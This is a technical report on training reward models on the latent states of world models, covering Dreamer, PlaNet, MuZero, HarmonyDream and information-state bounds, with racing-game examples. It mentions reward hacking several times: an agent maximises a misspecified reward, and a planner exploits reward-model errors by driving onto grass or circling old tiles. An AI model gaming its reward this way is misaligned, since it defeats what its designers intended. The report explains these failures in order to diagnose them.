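# Learning reward models on the latent states of world models

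## World models, latent states and reward in imagined futures

A world model is a neural network, or several joined together, that learns to simulate how an agent's surroundings will change in response to the agent's actions. Many world models predict a compact internal description of the situation, the latent state, because predicting every pixel of a camera image is slow and mostly unnecessary. Another network, the reward model, can then score how good each latent state is, so the agent can compare courses of action without carrying any of them out. This is attractive for robots, because practice with a half-trained agent is slow and can break things, though researchers have developed most of the methods in video games and simulated robotics. However, the agent maximises one network's prediction of reward in a future that another network predicted. The rest of this report is about how far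 doing so also increases the reward the agent's designers intended.

### Reward, return, policy and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step an agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. The environment answers with a new observation and a number, the reward, which scores that one step. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into an action. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

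$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, illustrates how the discount factor γ affects the value of a delayed reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains a little by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count.

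A value function estimates the expected return from a given state under a given policy. Value is easy to confuse with reward, but a racing car that enters a bend far too fast may receive a high reward on that step even though its state has a very low value.

CarRacing-v0, a standard test environment, is a convenient example. The agent sees a track from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking. Each trial uses a newly generated track. The agent earns more reward by visiting as many track tiles as possible in the least time, so time spent on the grass, where there are no tiles, lowers its score. The task counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials, which allows very few driving mistakes.

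An agent practising in an imagined future needs a source of reward, because the real game isn't there to supply it. The game's reward code can look up the car's exact position and the list of tiles it has visited, but the agent gets only pixels and a reward number after each real step. It never sees the rule that produced the number. That is enough for practice in the real game, but for imagined practice either somebody has to write a second rule that works on imagined states or the agent has to learn to predict the reward. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* that earlier planners with learned dynamics typically assumed access to both the true state and the reward function, and that neither may be available in practice.

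For some goals, nobody can write a reward rule, so the scores have to come from people's judgements. A written rule can also be wrong. Murphy explains that an agent may maximise a misspecified reward and still not do what its user wanted, a problem known as reward hacking.

### One step of a recurrent world model

A single image rarely shows everything that bears on a decision. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where a picture of a door could come from many locations, each calling for a different action. On the race track, a frame does not show road that has already scrolled out of view. The latent state therefore usually has two parts. The latent code, z, encodes the current observation. The memory state, h, is what a recurrent network (one that feeds its own output back in at the next step) carries forward from the past.

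Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a version simple enough to follow by hand. One time step on the race track goes like this:

1. **Encode.** A network compresses the current frame into z. The frame has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and z has 32.
2. **Act.** A small controller takes z and h and outputs the steering, acceleration and braking.
3. **Update the memory.** The recurrent network takes the old h, the code z and the action a, and produces the new h.
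4. **Predict.** From the new h, the network outputs a probability distribution over the next z.
5. **Decode, if anyone wants a picture.** A decoder turns a code back into an image.

The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each of the 32 entries of z, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the system draws the entry at random from the resulting Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Training reduces the pixel difference between the original frame and its reconstruction, and adds a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) explain in the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, that this penalty limits how much information each code can hold and makes the world model more robust to unrealistic codes that the memory network may later generate.

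The memory network is an MDN-RNN: a recurrent neural network with a mixture density network as its output layer. It models

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

as a blend of five Gaussians. One Gaussian might do for describing a single frame, but futures can fork. A monster in a shooting game either fires or holds still, and a network that could only predict one central outcome would tend to land between the two, on something that never happens.

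The two networks were large compared with the controller, which had 867 adjustable numbers. (It had 288 inputs, 256 of them from the memory state, plus three outputs and three constants.) Because the controller was so small, the experiment is a fairly clean test of what each half of the latent state contributes. When Ha and Schmidhuber first gave the controller z alone, the car wobbled, missed the sharper corners and scored 632 ± 251. With both z and h, it scored 906 ± 21 and solved the task. A bigger controller, with 1,443 adjustable numbers, reached only 788 ± 141 on z alone, so extra capacity does not explain the difference. The memory state evidently held something useful for driving that the current frame's code lacked.

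### Prior and posterior in the recurrent state-space model

In that design the VAE came first and the memory network learned afterwards from its finished codes. Hafner and colleagues replaced the arrangement with a recurrent state-space model, whose parts all learn together, in an agent called PlaNet. The first three generations of Dreamer, the agent that followed PlaNet, kept it. In the notation of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the work that introduced DreamerV3, with x for the image, the parts are:

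$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ∼ means "drawn at random from". The second and third lines both give a distribution over the latent code for the same moment. The prior is the world model's prediction from memory alone, before the image arrives, and the posterior is its estimate once the image is available. Suppose the car is on a straight and the next bend is not yet in view. A good prior spreads its probability over codes for a left bend, a right bend and more straight road. If the frame then shows a left bend, the posterior concentrates on codes for a left bend.

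Training brings the posterior and prior closer together by including in the loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lowering this divergence trains the memory and the prior to predict the encoder's output, and it also pushes the encoder towards predictable codes. The reconstruction term counters this second effect by favouring codes that retain information about the input, since an empty code would be perfectly predictable but useless.

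In the VAE and MDN-RNN pair, the VAE encoder's output roughly corresponds to the posterior, and the MDN-RNN's five-Gaussian prediction to the prior. However, the VAE's encoder takes only the image as input, whereas the state-space model's encoder also takes h.

Hafner and colleagues tried the deterministic h and the random z each alone, and their experiments with PlaNet indicated that good planning needed both. A purely random state has trouble carrying information reliably over many steps, because it is resampled at every step. A purely deterministic state can represent only a single future, which makes the model's inaccuracies easy for a planner to exploit.

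The decoder supplies a rich training signal, because reconstructing the image forces information into the latent state, but PlaNet does not use it for planning. The decoder also lets people inspect the model's predictions. In *Dream to Control*, which introduced the first Dreamer agent, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) gave the world model five frames of an unfamiliar recording, ran it forward for 45 more steps using only the actions, and decoded the result into images that a person can compare with what happened.

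### Where the reward model enters

A reward model on the latent state is a network of the form

$$\hat r_t = r([h_t, z_t], a_t)$$

where the square brackets mean that the two vectors are laid end to end. When it is attached to the world model's own network it goes by the name of reward head. PlaNet and Dreamer leave the action out and predict reward from h and z alone. This is less of a restriction than it looks, because the memory update has already folded the previous action into h. The reward for *arriving* in a state is thus within reach without the extra input.

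An imagined trajectory begins at a latent state that the world model computed from real, recorded frames. From there on there are no more images. The policy, or a planner, proposes an action. The recurrent network updates h, the prior supplies a z, and the reward model scores the result. The loop repeats until the horizon, the number of steps after which the rollout stops. Writing s for the pair (h, z), Murphy gives the probability of a whole imagined trajectory as a product over its steps:

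$$\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)\; R(r_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The factors are the policy π, the learned dynamics 𝒯 and the learned reward R. The dynamics and reward normally stay fixed while the agent works out how to behave, and only its choice of actions varies.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the car's reward model has learned to predict about 1 for a step that reaches a new tile, 0 for a step that reaches none, and −0.1 for a step on the grass, and let γ = 0.9. If the car brakes before the bend, the predicted rewards over four imagined steps are 1, 0, 1, 1. If it stays on the throttle, they are 1, 1, −0.1, −0.1.

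| Imagined plan | Predicted rewards | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Brake, then steer | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.54 |
| Full throttle | 1, 1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1 + 0.9 − 0.081 − 0.073 ≈ 1.75 |

The agent brakes without the real car having touched the grass. With a horizon of two steps, it would have chosen full throttle, which scores 1.9 against 1 for braking. If the reward model wrongly scored the grass as new tiles, full throttle would earn 1 on all four steps, a discounted sum of about 3.44. The agent would then choose full throttle, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

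The reason for predicting futures and rewards in latent space is speed. PlaNet evaluates thousands of action sequences at every time step. Hafner and colleagues note that it can do this without generating images because the reward is a function of the latent state.

DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.997. If rewards are constant, those steps account for less than 5 per cent of the total discounted return, and the value function has to estimate the rest. It learns mainly from returns computed from predicted rewards, so errors in the reward model affect estimates of return well beyond the few steps that the model scores directly.

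Dreamer also trains its reward model on one kind of state and uses it on another. During training, the model learns from posterior states, which are inferred using the images in recorded experience. Imagined futures have no images, so there the model scores states drawn from the prior.

### From a hand-written reward to a learned one

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2018 revival of world models as an explicit homage to a controller-and-model design that Schmidhuber published in 1990. The 2018 system had no reward model. In the car-racing experiment, the world model never received the rewards, and the controller learned from scores in the real game. To train a controller wholly inside the world model, Ha and Schmidhuber used a Doom scenario in which the player dodges fireballs, and defined the reward by hand as the number of time steps survived. The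 world model then had to predict only the next latent vector z and whether the player had died. The resulting controller survived an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, against the 750 required. This reward suits a task where staying alive is the whole goal, but counting steps would not teach a car to follow a track. Later in 2018, PlaNet trained a reward model jointly with the latent dynamics. Hafner and colleagues carried this over to Dreamer in 2019, where a policy learns from the imagined rewards. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), pretrains a large video model first and adds the reward head afterwards.

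### The order of work

The steps come in much the same order whichever design an engineer picks. The latent state comes first, because a reward model cannot score information that the encoder has discarded. If z and h do not capture the edge of the road, the reward model cannot learn the difference between tarmac and grass. The engineer next chooses the reward model's inputs, which can be h, z, the action or some combination, then fits the model to recorded rewards, human judgements or demonstrations. The fitted model is used to choose actions, either by searching over imagined sequences or by training a policy on them. Testing comes last and has to cover the behaviour that the planning produced as well as the recordings used for fitting, because, as Ha and Schmidhuber warned, a policy that learns inside a world model tends to visit states far from the training data, where the world model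 is wrong.

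## Training a latent state that holds what the reward depends on

An engineer can train the reward model together with the world model, so that errors in predicted reward change what the latent state represents, or train the world model first and then fit a reward model to its latent states. In both cases, the reward model can use only the information that the encoder keeps.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the VAE that produces their latent state first, using a pixel-by-pixel loss that gave road tiles no more importance than bricks. The VAE reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in Doom, which doesn't affect survival, but failed to reproduce the road tiles in the racing game, which count toward the score. They suggested that training the VAE alongside a network that predicts rewards might focus it on the parts of the image that matter, but that it might then need retraining for each new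 task.

### The joint loss

Dreamer trains everything together. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, describe its loss as a weighted sum of three terms. In the notation used so far:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_o \mathcal{L}_o + w_r \mathcal{L}_r + w_d \mathcal{L}_d$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{observation:}\quad & \mathcal{L}_o = -\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{reward:}\quad & \mathcal{L}_r = -\log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
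\text{dynamics:}\quad & \mathcal{L}_d = \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the image badly, the second when the reward head predicts the reward badly, and the third when the prior is far from the posterior. Each term produces a gradient, which determines how far and in which direction training changes each adjustable number in the model. The gradients pass back through the decoder, the reward head and the prior into the encoder and memory they share, so the latent state is a compromise between reducing each of the three terms.

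Engineers commonly set all three weights to about 1. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues split the third term into two parts, with a weight of 1 for moving the prior towards the posterior and 0.1 for moving the posterior towards the prior. They also ignore either part when it falls below a small threshold, so that training focuses on predicting images and rewards.

Equal weights do not give the terms equal influence. The log-probability of an image is a sum over every pixel and colour channel, which for a 64 × 64 colour image means 12,288 terms. The reward contributes one. With the simple Gaussian losses of the earlier Dreamers, each term is half a squared error. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the decoder is off by 0.05 on every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the reward head is off by 0.5, a bad miss if a new tile is worth 1:

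$$\mathcal{L}_o = \tfrac12 \times 12{,}288 \times 0.05^2 \approx 15.4 \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \tfrac12 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$$

The image term is over 120 times as large as the reward term. Making the decoder 1 per cent more accurate would lower the total loss by about 0.31, while predicting the reward perfectly would lower it by only 0.125. If the latent state has room for one more detail, storing the bricks would lower the loss more than storing what the reward depends on.

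### HarmonyDream's diagnosis and remedy

Ma and colleagues found a gap of about this size when they trained DreamerV2 on tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss. On three tasks (pulling a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering in a screw), raising the reward weight from 1 to 10 or 100 could let the agent learn from far less experience.

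To find out what went wrong at the default reward weight, Ma and colleagues trained agents on one fixed set of recordings of the lever task. In the example they show, the arm fails to lift the lever. The default world model had learned a false link between the arm's movement and the lever's, and it predicted both the next states and the rewards incorrectly. With a reward weight of 100, the world model tracked whether the lever had really moved. Beyond this one example, they tested how well the simulator's true state could be recovered from the latent states, and the errors were lower with the higher weight.

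This failure is serious for an agent that learns in imagination, because the agent could receive imagined reward for waving its arm near the lever.

HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. It gives each loss a learned scale σ and minimises

$$\sum_{i \in \{o, r, d\}} \left[ \frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\sigma_i} + \log(1 + \sigma_i) \right]$$

Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the best σ for each loss would be its own average, and every weighted loss would come out at exactly 1. The trouble is that a tiny reward loss would then receive an enormous weight, which can destabilise training. Adding the 1 softens this, and a loss that averages L settles at a weighted size of

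$$\frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4/\mathcal{L}}}$$

In the made-up example, the image term shrinks from 15.4 to 0.94 and the reward term grows from 0.125 to 0.30, so their ratio falls from more than 120 to about 3.

On visual robotics tasks, the change raised DreamerV2's results by 10 to 69 percentage points. The agent succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time on Meta-world's Push task and more than 90 per cent on Assembly, where plain DreamerV2 never learned a useful policy. The same balancing raised DreamerV3 to 136.5 per cent of mean human performance on Atari 100K, which allows only a little play on each video game. But Ma and colleagues report only marginal gains where the picture is clean and the important objects are large, as in the standard DeepMind Control Suite (simulated robots and pendulums) and Crafter, a simple Minecraft-like game.

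They also tried removing the image loss altogether, which made DreamerV2 do worse and its results vary a lot between runs. The reward is only one number per step, often zero, and that seems to be too little to learn a latent state from.

### What happens when one gradient is cut

Blocking one of the training signals shows more directly which one shapes the latent state. If the reward head's gradient is blocked, the head still learns to predict reward from whatever the latent state contains, but its errors no longer change the encoder or the memory. The decoder's gradient can be blocked in the same way. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2021), which introduced DreamerV2, reports both experiments on 55 Atari games. The scores below are fractions of the human world record, capped at 1 and averaged over the games.

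| DreamerV2 variant | Mean score | Games better | Games worse | Games tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gradients | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| Reward gradient blocked | 0.24 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Image gradient blocked | 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

The agent failed without the image gradient, but its performance barely changed without the reward gradient. Hafner and colleagues repeated the experiment with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, blocking the value gradient along with the reward gradient. Performance again depended mostly on image reconstruction.

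I think this result is compatible with HarmonyDream's finding that the reward loss matters a great deal, because blocking a gradient that was already a hundred times too weak should not change much. The ablation removed the reward gradient at its usual strength, where it contributes little, while HarmonyDream found that it can contribute much more when strengthened. DreamerV2 also trained on 200 million frames per game, while HarmonyDream's Meta-world agents had between 250,000 and a million steps, so a weakness that only slows learning would show up more clearly in HarmonyDream's experiments.

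Even after extensive play, DreamerV2 did poorly on the Atari game Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the pixel reconstruction loss did almost nothing to make the world model represent the ball.

### MuZero's state

MuZero, an agent that plans by searching a tree of possible moves, has no image loss at all. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives its training loss for a model run K steps forward from a recorded situation:

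$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ \mathrm{CE}(\hat\pi^k, \pi^k) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat v^k, v^k) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r^k, r^k) \right]$$

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a predicted distribution fits its target. The three targets are the policy π, the value v and the reward r. The reward target comes from the recording, and the policy target comes from MuZero's own search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero and states that the hidden state need not hold enough information to reconstruct the observation or match the true state of the environment. Theorists call such a model value-equivalent, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's loss in those terms. A value-equivalent model has to get the values right, but it can leave out anything that never affects them.

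MuZero's extra training targets must partly explain why it works when DreamerV2 without image reconstruction does not. A value summarises many future rewards, so it carries information even on steps where the reward is zero. Computing power is probably another reason. Hafner and colleagues list the original MuZero at 20 billion Atari frames and DreamerV2 at 200 million. They also list a MuZero variant that used 200 million frames but still needed 80 accelerator-days, compared with 10 for DreamerV2.

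Learning to reconstruct images can still help MuZero. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added a reconstruction loss and found that the model became more faithful, although planning played much the same role. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on five games. With the decoder, MuZero played slightly better at Go and Gomoku, and the effect on the Atari games varied.

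### Dreamers without image reconstruction

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) applies MuZero's idea to DreamerV3. It blocks the image gradient and trains the world model to also predict the value and the action the agent just took. Predicting the action ties the latent state to things the agent can influence, which helps when rewards are rare.

MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points across 20 standard control tasks, against 739.6 for DreamerV3. Its average fell to 628.8 without the value prediction, 648.0 without the action prediction, and 505.4 without either. A latent state can evidently be trained without the gradient from image reconstruction if other training signals, such as these two predictions, replace it.

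The difference became dramatic when Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of driving cars:

| Agent | Plain background | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 739.6 | 83.6 |
| MuDreamer | 784.7 | 517.0 |

A random policy scores 47.9 in the video version, so DreamerV3 had learned almost nothing. When Burchi and Timofte decoded its latent states, they found background detail where the robot's body should have been. MuDreamer's decoded images showed the body in front of a blurred background. On the task of catching a small ball in a cup, MuDreamer scored 904.5 and DreamerV3 scored 27.9.

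MuDreamer does not work well on every task. On the sparse-reward version of the cart-and-pole task, it scored 0.0 with video backgrounds and 582.0 with a plain background, compared with 792.9 for DreamerV3 on the plain background. Hauri and Zenke trained MuDreamer on Crafter, where it scored only 7.3 per cent. They attribute this to actions carrying comparatively little information in that game.

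Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, use a different substitute for the decoder. A network turns each image into a list of continuous features, and a predictor has to forecast those features from the memory state before the image arrives. The obvious risk is collapse, where the network makes the features constant and the forecasts become perfect and worthless. To prevent it, Hauri and Zenke block the gradient from the forecasting loss into the target features and let the predictor learn faster than the rest. Their results on Crafter, where the score gives extra weight to rare achievements, were as follows:

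| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (published result) | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradient blocked | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP, no feature forecasting | 3.2 ± 1.2% |

Dreamer-CDP matches DreamerV3 on this score but collected less total reward (9.8 against 11.7). The last row is consistent with HarmonyDream's result that reward alone provides too little signal to learn from. In the third row, blocking the reward gradient lowers the score by about a fifth, noticeably more than it lowered DreamerV2's score on Atari.

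Small objects are the speciality of Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*. Their loss compares features of the image with a linear readout of the latent state, using a matrix C of correlations between the two:

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum trains each feature of the readout to match its counterpart in the image, and the second penalizes different features for duplicating each other. Because the method first rescales every feature to the same spread, a feature that responds to a tiny ball can count as much as one that responds to the whole floor.

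To test this, Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects in five control tasks, cutting the ball to a twelfth of its size and the pole to a twentieth of its width. R2-Dreamer beat DreamerV3 and the other agents by a wide margin. They designed this benchmark themselves, so I would want to see the result confirmed elsewhere. Randomly shifting the training images, a common way to prevent collapse, clearly hurt performance on these tasks, probably because it disturbs the fine detail that matters. That finding is useful whatever method an engineer picks. R2-Dreamer also trained 1.59 times as fast as their version of DreamerV3. They have not yet tested R2-Dreamer on moving backgrounds.

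### When the task changes

Suppose the racing agent has learned its latent state from the tile reward alone, and its designers later add a penalty for driving close to a marshal who stands beside the track. Under the old reward, the marshal had no effect on reward, value or the best action, so a MuZero-style state could leave out the marshal. If it did, a new reward model can't recover the marshal from that state, however much labelled data it is trained on, and the encoder must be retrained on the original images. A state trained to reconstruct images is more likely to contain the marshal already, provided the marshal covers enough pixels.

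The argument for this loss is stronger than the direct evidence. DreamerV2 improved on 15 games when its reward gradient was blocked, and Hafner and colleagues suggest that a state less specialised to past rewards may generalise better to new situations, but the reward in each game stayed the same. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) provides more direct evidence. MuZero's model evaluated unseen policies poorly, which limited how far further planning could improve on the current policy. A new reward usually requires a new policy, so I expect the model to be inaccurate there too. In normal use, MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions to which its current policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those.

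The reverse approach is to train the latent state without reward and then fit a small reward model for each task. The part of training that takes the most compute can then use recordings without reward labels. Hafner and colleagues drew this lesson from the DreamerV3 ablation, and Dreamer 4, which adds its reward head late, works in roughly this order. But because the encoder is trained without reward, it may leave out details that a later task's reward depends on, as happened with the road tiles in Ha and Schmidhuber's model.

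### Failures have to be in the data

A reward-free state also depends heavily on the recordings used to train it. For the Doom experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 runs from a random policy. A random player survives about 210 steps on average, and a run can last 2,100, so nearly every recording must have ended in death. This was convenient because their world model had to learn to predict death.

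If the training recordings come only from expert racing drivers who never leave the road, the encoder has never had to represent a car on the grass, and may well give such a frame a code close to that of ordinary tarmac. The reward model has also never been trained on a low score for grass. Adding labels later supplies the missing scores but doesn't fix the encoder. The dynamics model will also be unreliable at predicting what happens after the car slides off. This matters more for planning than for imitation, because a planner will evaluate full throttle into the bend whether or not any expert tried it.

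In a hard game, a random player never gets far enough to make informative mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, the world model is retrained on what happened, the policy is improved, and the process repeats. Each round adds the current policy's mistakes to the training data. On a real robot, some of those mistakes are too expensive to make on purpose, so the engineer needs examples of them from a simulator, old logs or staged near-misses.

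### Which option to choose

| Situation | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| One fixed reward, clean images, large objects | Joint training with a decoder; the default weights are usually adequate |
| Small objects that decide the reward | Joint training with balanced losses, or R2-Dreamer's correlation loss; no random image shifts |
| Distracting backgrounds | Block the image gradient and predict value and actions as well as reward; be wary if rewards are sparse |
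| Tasks that will change | Train the state without the reward gradient, fit a new reward head for each task, and keep the original images |

The choice is hard when the tasks will change and small objects will matter, which combines the second and fourth rows. Raising the reward weight protects only the objects that the current reward depends on, and pixel reconstruction tends to lose small ones. A loss on learned features with the reward gradient blocked looks like the best option, but the closest result, Dreamer-CDP's 12.7 per cent on Crafter, doesn't test changing tasks because the game's reward stayed fixed.

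## Choosing what the reward model reads

Even if the latent state holds everything the reward depends on, an engineer can connect the reward model to the wrong part of it. The input can be the latent code z, the memory state h, both, or the image decoded from them, each with or without the action. PlaNet and Dreamer use h and z, as does DROPJ, a method that learns rewards from human judgements of imagined clips. Using both h and z is most clearly justified when the reward depends on something that happened earlier.

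### A tile that pays only once

Suppose a racing game gives 10 points when the car first reaches a tile and nothing on later visits. The tile doesn't change colour, so the frame looks the same each time. (The real game rewards visited tiles and deducts 0.1 points per frame, according to *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019).) An encoder that takes only the image, like Ha and Schmidhuber's VAE, produces the same z for the first visit and later ones.

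A reward model that reads only z must therefore predict the same number, c, for both. If a share p of the training frames are revisits, its average squared error is

$$(1-p)(10-c)^2 + p\,c^2$$

which is smallest at c = 10(1 − p). With half the frames revisits, the best prediction is 5. The remaining error of 25 won't shrink with a larger network or more data of the same kind.

A planner might compare two options for the next few seconds, driving on to ten new tiles or circling over ten old ones. The predicted reward is 50 points for each, but driving on would earn 100 and circling would earn nothing. If a tight circle lets the car cross twelve old tiles in the same time, the prediction for circling rises to 60 and the planner chooses it. A reward model that outputs a distribution could represent the uncertainty, with half the probability on 0 and half on 10, but the mean would still be 5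 per tile. Retraining on data from the circling car doesn't help much, because once nine frames in ten are revisits, the prediction falls to 1 for every tile, including the new ones.

A model that reads both h and z can predict 10 for the new tile and 0 for the old one, provided the recurrent network has kept a record of the tiles the car has crossed. The reward loss encourages the network to keep that record, but image prediction does little to encourage it, because the frames look identical whether or not the car has already crossed the tile. A drawback of training the latent state without the reward gradient is therefore that a reward head added afterwards could read both h and z and still predict 5.

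In a recurrent state-space model, the encoder takes both h and the image as input, so z can also hold some of the memory. Copying information from h into z doesn't increase the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because the prior also takes h as input and can predict the copy. A reward head that reads only z may therefore work if its gradient trains the encoder to copy the information the head needs. If the world model is frozen, the gradient can't change the encoder, and z may lack that information.

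### Memory alone, decoded images and actions

| Input | Prediction for new tile | Prediction for old tile | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z from an image-only encoder | 5 | 5 | No record of the past |
| h | Near 10 | Near 0 | Lacks the newest frame |
| h and z | 10 | 0 | Works only if h kept the record |
| Decoded image | 5 | 5 | Slow, and shows only what a frame can show |

The network computes h before the current frame arrives. If the car might slide onto the grass just short of a new tile, h is the same whether or not it does, and the best reward prediction from h is an average over the two outcomes. In principle, a planner that maximises expected return needs only this average. But the reward model has to learn it from noisier training data, because the same h can occur with different recorded rewards.

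A decoded image can't contain more information than the latents h and z that produced it, and decoding one at every imagined step takes time. But decoded images let a person look at exactly what the reward model scored, and a reward model that reads images can keep working after an engineer replaces the world model.

Whether the reward model needs the action as an input depends partly on whether it scores the state before or after the action. LunarLander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft must land softly on a pad, subtracts 0.30 points for each step of main-engine thrust and 0.03 for a side engine, so its reward depends on the action. Dreamer's reward head scores the state after the thrust, where h already includes the action. *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019) scores the state before the action, using a model of the form R(z, a). That model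 needs the action as an input and must predict the action's consequences as well as score them. An engineer can accidentally switch between these two tasks by shifting the recorded rewards by one step.

The policy's inputs matter too. In *ReCoRe*, a world model for visual navigation, Poudel, Pandya and colleagues (2023) give the reward head both parts of the latent state but write the policy and value function as depending only on the random part, z. This may be shorthand, since their code builds on DreamerV2. If it is meant literally, the policy could be unable to act on a distinction that its reward model makes. For example, if z is the same for new and old tiles, the policy must steer the same way at both.

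### When the latent state is sufficient

Let τ be the whole history: every observation so far and every earlier action. The latent state is sufficient for predicting the reward if, for every history and every action,

$$p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t, a_t) = p(r_t \mid \tau_t, a_t)$$

where r is the reward that follows the action. In words, someone who had the full recording could not predict the reward any better than someone who had only h, z and the action. The image-only z fails this test, because the full recording shows whether the car has been on the tile before.

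*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that, if met exactly, ensure that planning from a latent state loses nothing compared with planning from the full history. First, the latent state must predict the expected reward as well as the full history would, though it need not predict the reward's whole distribution. Second, it must predict its own next value as well as the full history would. If the reward is for visiting new tiles, a latent state containing only a flag for "this tile is new" would determine the current reward but fail the second condition, because predicting the next flag requires a record of visited tiles.

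World models are usually trained to meet a stronger requirement, predicting the next observation. Subramanian and colleagues show that a state meets the second condition if it predicts the next observation and the agent can update it step by step. Such a state may also store a lot that planning doesn't need. In one of their examples, the environment has two parts that evolve independently, and the reward depends on only one. That part alone is sufficient for planning, even though it can't predict the rest of the observation. The irrelevant part could be, for instance, a video playing behind a simulated robot.

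A learned state will satisfy the conditions only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues call it an approximate information state if two errors stay within fixed limits for every history and action:

- The predicted reward differs from the true expected reward by at most ε.
- The predicted distribution over the next latent state is within a distance δ of the true one.

The optimal value computed from the latent state is then within α of the true optimal value, where

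$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\,\rho\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor ρ measures how sharply the estimated value can change as the distribution over latent states changes. A policy that is optimal in the learned model loses at most 2α in the real environment.

The tile game shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose the track is endless, the car crosses one tile per step, γ = 0.9, and every frame gives the same z. The reward model always predicts 5, so ε = 5, and δ = 0 because z never changes. The formula gives α = 5/0.1 = 50. Driving on is worth 10/0.1 = 100 and circling is worth 0, but the learned model values both at 50, so it is wrong by α in each case. If the agent happens to circle, the two errors add up to a loss of 100, or 2α.

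This bound is more useful for diagnosing faults than for certifying a system. The limits ε and δ must hold for every history, including unrecorded ones, so average test error can't establish them. Dividing by 1 − γ also magnifies small errors. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, a reward error of 0.01 at every step allows a loss of up to 6.7 even if the dynamics are perfect. But the bound separates two faults that need different fixes. A large ε means that the reward model predicts badly or that its input lacks relevant information. A large δ means that the latent state doesn't predict its own future, which a better reward head won't fix.

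Subramanian and colleagues note that Ha and Schmidhuber's design resembles a version of this construction in which the agent compresses each observation before storing it in memory. The bound also covers that version, and any detail lost in compression adds to ε or δ.

### Using extra information during training

During training, the engineer often has information that the agent won't have later. A simulator can list the tiles the car has visited, for example, and a laboratory robot can carry extra sensors. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, worked out when this is legitimate. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that can't observe the full state of its environment.) Write i for the training information, which must contain everything the observation reveals about the state. Taking the observation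 together with the extra readings always satisfies this. A memory f that the agent can update from observations and actions alone is then sufficient for optimal control if

$$p(r, i' \mid \tau, a) = p(r, i' \mid f(\tau), a)$$

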